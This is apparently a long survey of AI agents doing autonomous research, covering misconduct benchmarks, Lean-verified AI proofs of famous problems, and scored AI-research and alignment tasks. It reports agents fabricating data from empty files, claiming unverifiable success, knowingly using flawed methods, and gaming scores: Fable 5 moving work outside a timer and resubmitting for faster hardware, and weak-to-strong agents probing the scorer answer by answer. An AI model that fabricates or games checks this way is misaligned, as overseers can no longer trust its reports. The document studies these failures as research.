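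Yang and colleagues built a benchmark to test what agents do when the honest response is to stop. Its 33 tasks can't be properly completed as set, for example because the data file is empty. They gave the tasks to seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and graded the reports and the records of each run against checklists. The work was unreliable in 34 percent of the 231 runs and outright misconduct in 16 percent. The worst model committed misconduct in 12 of its 33 tasks and the best, Claude, in one.

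In Claude's single case, the task was to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines, but the file held only column headings. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that did not appear in the data and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

The models did much better with familiar rules of data analysis. None used the test answers during training or reported only the favourable measures. They had more trouble with missing data, missing steps and tools they couldn't use. They may simply have learned the rules that textbooks repeat most often.

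Sometimes a model identified the problem and carried on anyway. One task was to estimate how much advertising increased sales at a company that set its advertising budget according to the previous month's sales. High sales therefore led to more advertising, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of the advertising. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro described this problem in a code comment but then used a simpler method and reported a return of about 1,099 percent, so the error did not come from a lack of knowledge.

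Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents made up data because the standard prompt told them not to stop, ask questions or report failure. They ran the three missing-data tasks 63 times with these instructions and 63 times without. Agents completed the task with made-up data in 57 percent of runs with the instructions and 56 percent without, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 21 percent to 3 percent when the instructions were removed. Even disclosure can be of limited use, because agents often put it in a section on limitations and left their conclusions unchanged.

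The benchmark has only three tasks of each kind, and its creators graded the results. Every task is a trap, so the results do not show that a third of ordinary AI research is unreliable. The agents also ran without reviewing software, and a better scaffold might have caught some of the problems.

### What checking changes

One safeguard is to accept a claim only if a record supports it. Chen (2025) tested this in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* on eight small computing tasks, such as training an image model. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reflect on and criticise its own work, reported success on all eight, but Chen could not verify any of these claims.

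A missing record doesn't prove that the agent invented anything, because it did not have to record its evidence. Chen also ran each task only once. Still, nobody could have relied on its report, and asking the agent to criticise itself had not solved the problem.

Chen then added a program that looked up each run in an experiment log afterwards and checked that it had finished and that the required files existed. This check rejected two tasks. Chen counts both as hallucinations, but the check stopped the false claims before they reached a report. In a further check before the run, three agents examined the plan for what evidence the task would leave behind and rejected vague or placeholder entries. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the eighth never started. The total running time was 26 minutes, compared with 24 for the unchecked agent.

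The first check was enough to catch unsupported claims, and the second mainly prevented wasted runs. Neither can show whether an experiment was worth doing or whether the conclusion follows from it, because the record of a badly designed experiment looks just like that of a good one.

In Fujimura's study, from October 2026, a person set the general area in a sentence or two, asking for societal problems that an agent could study with public data. In each run, the research agent, running on a recent OpenAI model, listed 15 or more possible questions, chose one after criticism from another model, did the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. A reviewer agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then repeated the calculations from the research agent's records, and the research agent revised its paper in response. Fujimura reported all five runs rather than selecting the best papers.

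The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in every first draft and objected mainly to how they were interpreted. In one study, the agent tested whether a new kind of satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water conditions. As a control, it shuffled the satellite data, which should have made them useless, but the shuffled data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The first draft's abstract still presented the improvement. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established that the satellite data improved the matching.

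This is a clear advance on the invented numbers that Beel and colleagues found, although much better models probably explain part of it. The remaining problem is interpreting the results, which is harder to check. A program can confirm that a number came from an experiment, but deciding what the number shows takes research judgement. In this case, another AI system supplied some of that judgement, and nobody reviewed the final versions to see whether the corrections were enough.

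The five papers were sound but not very original. Two other AI models, which saw only the papers, judged them to be at or near workshop level and gave them low marks for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they considered the main answer partly predictable from the study's setup. Four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite data. No human expert graded the papers, and Fujimura had refined the instructions over 13 earlier runs. He also decided to count the first of the five only after seeing its result. The study shows an agent can choose a question and carry it through to a checkable paper, but there is much less evidence that it can choose an important question.

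### What passing peer review shows

When a paper passes peer review, a few experts have judged that its question makes sense, its methods look reasonable and its conclusions seem to follow. No AI system could produce such a paper a few years ago. But reviewers usually work from the paper and seldom repeat the experiments, so they can miss the faults that the audits found. Luo and colleagues, cited by Fujimura, found that problems such as leaked test data and selective reporting are far easier to detect from an AI system's code and logs than from its paper alone.

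Human review is also noisy. In the NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee accepted had roughly an even chance of being accepted by the other. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A more useful measure is the share of all a system's papers that pass review, including those its makers would prefer not to submit.

The noise matters more when papers are cheap to produce. Suppose a system produces ten papers that one committee would reject, and each has the 17 percent chance of acceptance that the NeurIPS experiment implies. If the decisions are independent, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one paper will be accepted. Beel and colleagues paid $6 a paper in model fees, so at that rate all ten would cost $60. People could also submit ten such papers, but producing them would take months of work.

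In October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. The limit reduces the number of submissions but doesn't identify which papers are correct, and arXiv described it as a stopgap in response to AI.

Agents can also produce research faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a field or topic but no scientific ideas, and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They argue that peer review assumes an author has already checked the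 work, and that this first check disappears when agents produce more than their owners can read. A computer has checked some of the mathematical proofs step by step, so people don't need to check the reasoning in those.

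## Open problems solved by AI

The usual program for checking such proofs is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand. Once the proof is written in Lean's formal language, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

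In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems, most of them with proofs verified in Lean. These are the strongest cases of AI producing new knowledge, because there were no existing answers for a model to copy. The amount of research the AI did alone varies considerably between cases.

### Ten thousand agents on fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the speed can become infinite, even when the only outside force on the fluid is a smooth one.

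OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how this happened. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also included easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid without viscosity (internal friction) can blow up.

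Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Staff later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

So people chose the problem and decided where to focus the effort, while the agents worked out the proof. It is less clear whether the agents also came up with the approach. Most experts write the equations without an outside force, but Scientific American credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with realising that such a force alone might make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had pursued that idea with AI for about a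 year. By mid-August they had a proof for fluids without viscosity, and the rumour turned out to be about their work.

OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the unpublished proof, and that its own proofs differ significantly from it. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, so they could presumably have read published work on forces. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a result that needs no outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as stronger than OpenAI's.

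OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The programmer Simon Willison used the same price to estimate the cost of the whole effort. If a researcher's working day corresponds to 500,000 tokens, as in the tests that Chan and colleagues used, those 130 billion tokens equal more than a thousand years of work for one person.

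### Three days of running, or weeks of guidance

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about whether a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer must. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced this to a question about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. They conjectured that some input has a substantial influence on the value unless the value hardly varies or the polynomial's degree is very high.

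Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Switching x₄ changes the value by 0.5, while switching x₃ changes it by only 0.1. If there is always an influential input, an ordinary computer can keep reading influential inputs until the rest barely matter, then predict the quantum computer's answer.

Physical Superintelligence, a startup, ran its research system on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The company then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. The proof builds on earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he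 doesn't know how much the startup's scaffold contributed compared with the model. He thinks people would very probably have found a proof themselves, given some more years.

Human experts have understood this proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain it in four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, which they prepared with help from Anthropic's public models.

Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis took much more guidance. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If they do, mathematicians can estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size with the smallest possible error. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The resulting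 paper, Claude (2026), lists Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Sumner hadn't asked for this result, so in a small way Claude had found its own question.

Alpöge released a full proof in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and finding the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the main advances runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced, so another company's AI may have supplied part of the starting point. This proof is the most famous of the group, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy than the Aaronson–Ambainis proof because an expert chose the approach.

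### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians certified the proof within a day despite its length.

The week before, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed the four things they had to establish: that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that it didn't depend on a bug in Lean's kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms all four. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the statements, and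 several separately written checkers accepted the proof. One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The fourth check matters more when an AI system writes the proof, because the system could exploit a bug in the checker, which would be a kind of reward hacking. AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026 and found several in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in a checker unless someone asked it to.

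A human-written attempt at the same problem, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, and Masullo considers it far from ready. Without a formal version, experts have to check a draft like this argument by argument. But a Lean check doesn't show why a theorem is true, and mathematicians who now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true may need years to understand why.

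### Results by the hundred

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises, so people supplied little beyond the question. Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that only some of the results had Lean certificates and that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One result settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years, but she found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without help from AI.

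Seven weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s about two quantities that look almost the same. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no comparably quick method exists for the permanent.

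Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n matrix grows at least as fast as n raised to a power that grows roughly with the cube root of log n, so no fixed power of n is enough. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker. The two proofs seem to use similar techniques, and neither follows Geometric Complexity Theory, the programme Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack this question. Both come with Lean certificates.

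OpenAI followed with two results on linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The allowed plans form a many-sided shape, and one classic method moves along its edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether a path of at most n − d edges always connects two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions. This is true of a cube, which has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, because its opposite corners are 3 edges apart.

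In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5 percent more steps than the Hirsch conjecture allows. That left open whether any polynomial in n, the number of facets, and d, the dimension, could limit the number of steps. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers disagreed about the answer. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial can. It also produced an efficient algorithm for linear programming in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI disclosed neither the computing time nor how much people steered the model. The results are impressive mathematics, but they are poor evidence about autonomy because we don't know how much of the work people directed.

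A public model can do this kind of work too. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for connecting all the points in a network at the lowest total cost. Finding one had been an open problem for decades. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson quotes them as saying that their own part was to check the argument and then simplify it.

### Why mathematics suits autonomous work

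A proof checker rejects failed proofs automatically, so if 9,999 attempts fail and one passes, the problem is solved and nobody has to read the other 9,999. A company can therefore simply pay for a large number of attempts, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

For these famous problems, people had also completed the first of the six stages of a research project, choosing and stating a question, decades before any of these systems existed. There was no experiment to run, and Lean did part of the analysis by checking whether the result could be trusted. The remaining work was extremely hard, but unusually well suited to a machine that can keep trying things without getting tired.

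Published successes don't show how often such attempts work. One of the few success rates available is for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and it dates from 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems. It made small improvements on the best known solution in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems in September and announced a solution to one. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis can't be dismissed as a problem that happened to be easy for AI, because people had already been calling it the one to watch for decades. That is a good answer to the suspicion that companies pick their problems after the fact, but it doesn't give a success rate.

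### When the answer has to come from an experiment

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so only laboratory tests can show which of an AI system's ideas are right, as with Co-Scientist and Robin. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed new proteins to attach to five chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

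An 11 percent success rate is useful if tests are cheap. If every design has the same independent chance of binding, testing 26 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. But binding is an early step towards a medicine, and nobody can run thousands of clinical trials to find a design that works.

Noise causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas, ten of them right, and tests each with an experiment that detects 80 percent of the right ones and wrongly approves 5 percent of the rest. It will get eight real discoveries and about 50 false ones. Testing more ideas of the same quality would only add more of both. A proof checker would reject all the false ones.

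Parts of AI research resemble mathematics in that a computer can check the results. For example, if an agent rewrites a program to run faster, a computer can time the new version and compare its outputs with the original's. But finding out whether a training method produces a better model requires noisy experiments. Ten thousand agents can think about such a question at once, but they have to share the same chips to test their answers.

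Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes an OpenAI proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow as they get larger. This is a major discovery about algorithms, but it may not help improve AI, because it concerns growth at very large sizes and doesn't show how to train a better model on today's chips.

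Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can "definitely test", including making better AI. That is plausible for the parts of AI research that can be tested quickly and reliably. A developer can find out within a day whether a change raises a small model's score, but not whether it will improve a model a thousand times larger.

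## AI research tasks with a fixed score

Researchers build scored tasks from the parts of AI research that a computer can test quickly and reliably. An agent gets working code, a fixed amount of compute and a number to improve, such as the time the code takes to train a model. In the best designs, people attempt the same task under the same conditions, which provides a standard for judging the agent's score.

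### RE-Bench and its successors

*RE-Bench*, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues created for METR in 2024, contains seven tasks of this kind. Each participant got a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia chips for AI work) and a way to check the score at any time. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32-hour figure is based on the best of several shorter attempts, so it doesn't show what one person could do in 32 hours. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these failed, but a few were excellent. On a task about speeding up a small program that runs on the chip, both OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all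 nine experts who tried it.

Those models are long out of date, and eight hours is a short time for research. Many newer tests use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Loss measures how badly the model predicts new text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two over 82 successive records. *Aster* (2026) notes that the contest also produced Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training that the developers of the large language model Kimi K2 later used.

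*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested agents on reproducing 19 past records, with hints ranging from none to a short paper. AI systems have since set new records. *Aster* lists three, with gains of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The largest cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making better use of the chips' memory.

### The time horizon

Tadepalli based his estimate of the shrinking human share of research on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that nearly always completes ten-minute tasks, completes half of the two-hour tasks and almost never completes a full-day task has a time horizon of about two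 hours.

Time horizons have grown fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for one released a year after that.

According to METR (2026), a 12-hour horizon means that a model has a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take people 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, and METR notes that models usually finish much faster than people. A 50 percent success rate is also low for unattended work. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and the chances were independent, the model would complete it about 3 percent of the time.

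The measure now has too few long tasks. The Decoder reports that METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long, so one extra success would raise the success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. METR therefore treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Adding longer tasks would help, but METR would need to find out how long each one takes people, which could require days or weeks of expert work per task.

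### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which is measured in dollars instead of hours. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent does better than the person on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. The budget includes compute for experiments, which the time horizon leaves out.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. It worked out that each 1 percent gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, using interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates for the other records. The agents then started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Each could use up to 32 GPUs (the type of chip that trains AI models), five days and $10,000.

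Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. Two older models had a horizon of zero because their apparent progress disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. By the end, Opus 4.8 had made the program about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 had made it about 1 percent faster. At METR's rate, spending $10,000 on people would have made it about 4 percent faster.

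METR explains the shortfall by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly strips them, leaving nothing for a second agent of the same kind, so running an agent twice doesn't double the gain.

The dollar figures are rough. If a 1 percent gain costs only $1,000 in human labour, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost, because contestants also spend many hours thinking and talking about ideas. Its software also let the agents run many wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. Both problems make the agents look worse than they are, but cheaper experiments would not have changed the final gains, which were small.

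### A 52-fold speed-up

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests internally how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

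The starting code explains much of the difference between 52-fold and 1.5 percent. By the time METR's agents started on the NanoGPT program, people had spent nearly two years removing its inefficiencies. Anthropic warns that its 52-fold figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is still sound because they all started from the same code. The human figure is less informative, since someone with a week instead of a day might achieve well over a 4-fold speed-up.

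### Agents on alignment problems

Anthropic has also tested agents on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

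The score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes. Suppose the weak teacher answers 60 percent of test questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80 percent if it trained on the right answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75 percent using only the weak teacher's answers scores 0.75, because it closes 15 of the 20 percentage points between them.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. The agents proposed the methods, designed the experiments and shared their findings. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, but still scored almost three times as high as the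 researchers.

The comparison with people is tilted in the agents' favour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adapting old methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test questions.

Results on other problems are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method worked on mathematics but made the model worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. This method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. A different one reached 0.97, although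 Anthropic's summary describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the most effective. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' methods can work on large models, though one failed attempt doesn't rule it out.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested more problems in a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents reduce ten failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, and every method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to help on every one to score above zero.

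In an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods achieved between 26 percent of the possible improvement, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large, though even those were small by current standards.

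Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also gave some agents a researcher's idea to start from, and those agents did no better than the others. When attempts take few resources and the benchmarks are good, the first idea may matter less than the number of attempts.

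In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised directly for that audit, so the trained model and the released one may differ more in other situations.

### New ideas and better settings

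An agent can raise a score by finding a new method or by adjusting the settings of an old one. In METR's speedrun test, the agents mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by varying the same few numbers. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reach the chips, which it devised after studying how long each part of the program took to run.

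Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a larger experiment of 153 runs across 18 models. It used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster code doesn't help and the agent has to change how the model learns. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access, and some runs lasted more than a week.

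Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 36 percent and GPT-5.5 8 percent. No run produced a fundamentally new method. All the techniques that worked resembled published ones, which the models could have learned in training. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is due to a limit of the models or the design of the contest.

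Most models tried similar ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or treated a crash caused by their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that lowered the score separately but raised it together. These habits take research judgement, so scored tasks can measure some of it.

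The exact ranking is less reliable because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of three or more runs. But chance is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead of nearly 200 steps.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, recorded both what agents changed and how they scored. In each of the ten tasks, an agent has four hours on one GPU to improve an existing research program's method for producing a model. The researchers then run the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the model with a test the agent couldn't use. Matching the original program gives a score of 0.1, and a perfect model would score 1.

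The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts did worse than the original program or produced no usable model. The scale makes these results look worse than they are. On one task, a perfect score would require a very small model to solve every problem in a set of programming challenges, but the original program produced a model that solved only 13 percent. Chi and colleagues didn't have people attempt the tasks, so it isn't clear what a good score would be.

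Their count of what the agents changed is more useful. An AI model classified 263 submissions. In 141, the agent had changed only how training ran, such as how long it lasted or which saved copy of the model to keep. In the other 122, the agent had changed how the model learned, for example by giving it different data or a different goal. These 122 submissions scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, which probably explains part of the difference. The share of submissions with such changes also rose when systems were set to reason for longer, from 8 percent at the lowest setting to 64 percent at the highest.

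Even changing how the model learns doesn't require a new idea. On one task, the agents with perfect scores replaced trial-and-error learning with imitation of correct solutions, a well-known alternative.

The clearest case of an agent bringing something new to a contest is Fable 5's result in a speedrun with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The goal is to train a program as fast as possible to classify the images with 94 percent accuracy, and the record was 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat it, but Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, a gain of 7.6 percent, mainly by training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. Contestants in other image speedruns had used this trick for years, but none of the public solutions to this one did. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also considered it but didn't test it. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that a known solution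 already included it.

Agents may be no less original than people. Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate the novelty of methods for two of their failures. The agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42, and the human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. When agents could pursue only ideas that the AI judge considered novel, their novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and their benchmark results were at least as good. An AI model is a doubtful judge of originality, but the result suggests that agents stay close to known methods partly because ordinary scored tasks don't reward originality.

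### Gaming the score

The automatic timer showed a 22 percent gain for Fable 5 on CIFAR-10, about three times the real one. Fable 5 had moved some of the data preparation outside the timed part of the program and added a 60-second pause beforehand to let the chip cool. It also resubmitted the same program repeatedly to try to get a faster machine. In its notes, it distinguished these tricks from "genuine" speed-ups, but it used them anyway, often after an automatic message to keep improving.

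The agents in the weak-to-strong study found other loopholes. On mathematics problems, one ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which were correct. Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught. However, they had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

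Cheating was much rarer in Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures, where another AI model had to approve the code before each run. They found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score better only by chance. Prime Intellect had seen agents exploit chance in earlier runs, so it required an average over eight training runs with fixed random starting values. Hundreds of automated audits then found no cheating. The rate of cheating therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and people have to work to keep it low.

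### What a high score predicts

A high score is good evidence that an agent can make code faster, tune a training method or fix a fault that people already know how to measure. Such work is a large part of AI research. Like Hanson, Anthropic argues that most progress comes from small steps, and the speedrun supports this. Since January 2025, contestants have more than halved the training time without any single change contributing more than 8 percent. An agent could therefore speed up research considerably without ever having an original idea.

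How much AI would speed up research is harder to predict from a score, because agents gain less when people have already improved the starting point. Agents made Anthropic's test code 52 times as fast, reduced Prime Intellect's step count by 17 percent, and beat a recent speedrun record by 1 to 1.5 percent. Experts have also spent years improving the main training code at a leading company, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide. But the smallest gains came from older models. Fable 5 beat a CIFAR-10 record that Opus 4.8 couldn't, so it might also do better than Opus 4.8 on METR's test.

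Scores are weakest as evidence that AI systems can choose a problem and decide how to measure success, because people had already done both in all these tests. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing measures that agents can't game. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which is too slow for an agent to make 150 quick attempts at the problem.

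The expenditure horizon is defined only as long as people overtake the agent at some budget. METR notes that if agents did better at every budget throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. In July 2026, people overtook the best agent at $3,300 in a contest that had already received about $250,000 worth of human work.

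## Tests of open-ended research

Testing whether an agent can choose its own methods and measure of success takes much more work than running a scored task. No program can identify a good answer to a question that nobody has answered, so experts usually have to read each agent's work. Most tests therefore cover only a few projects.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

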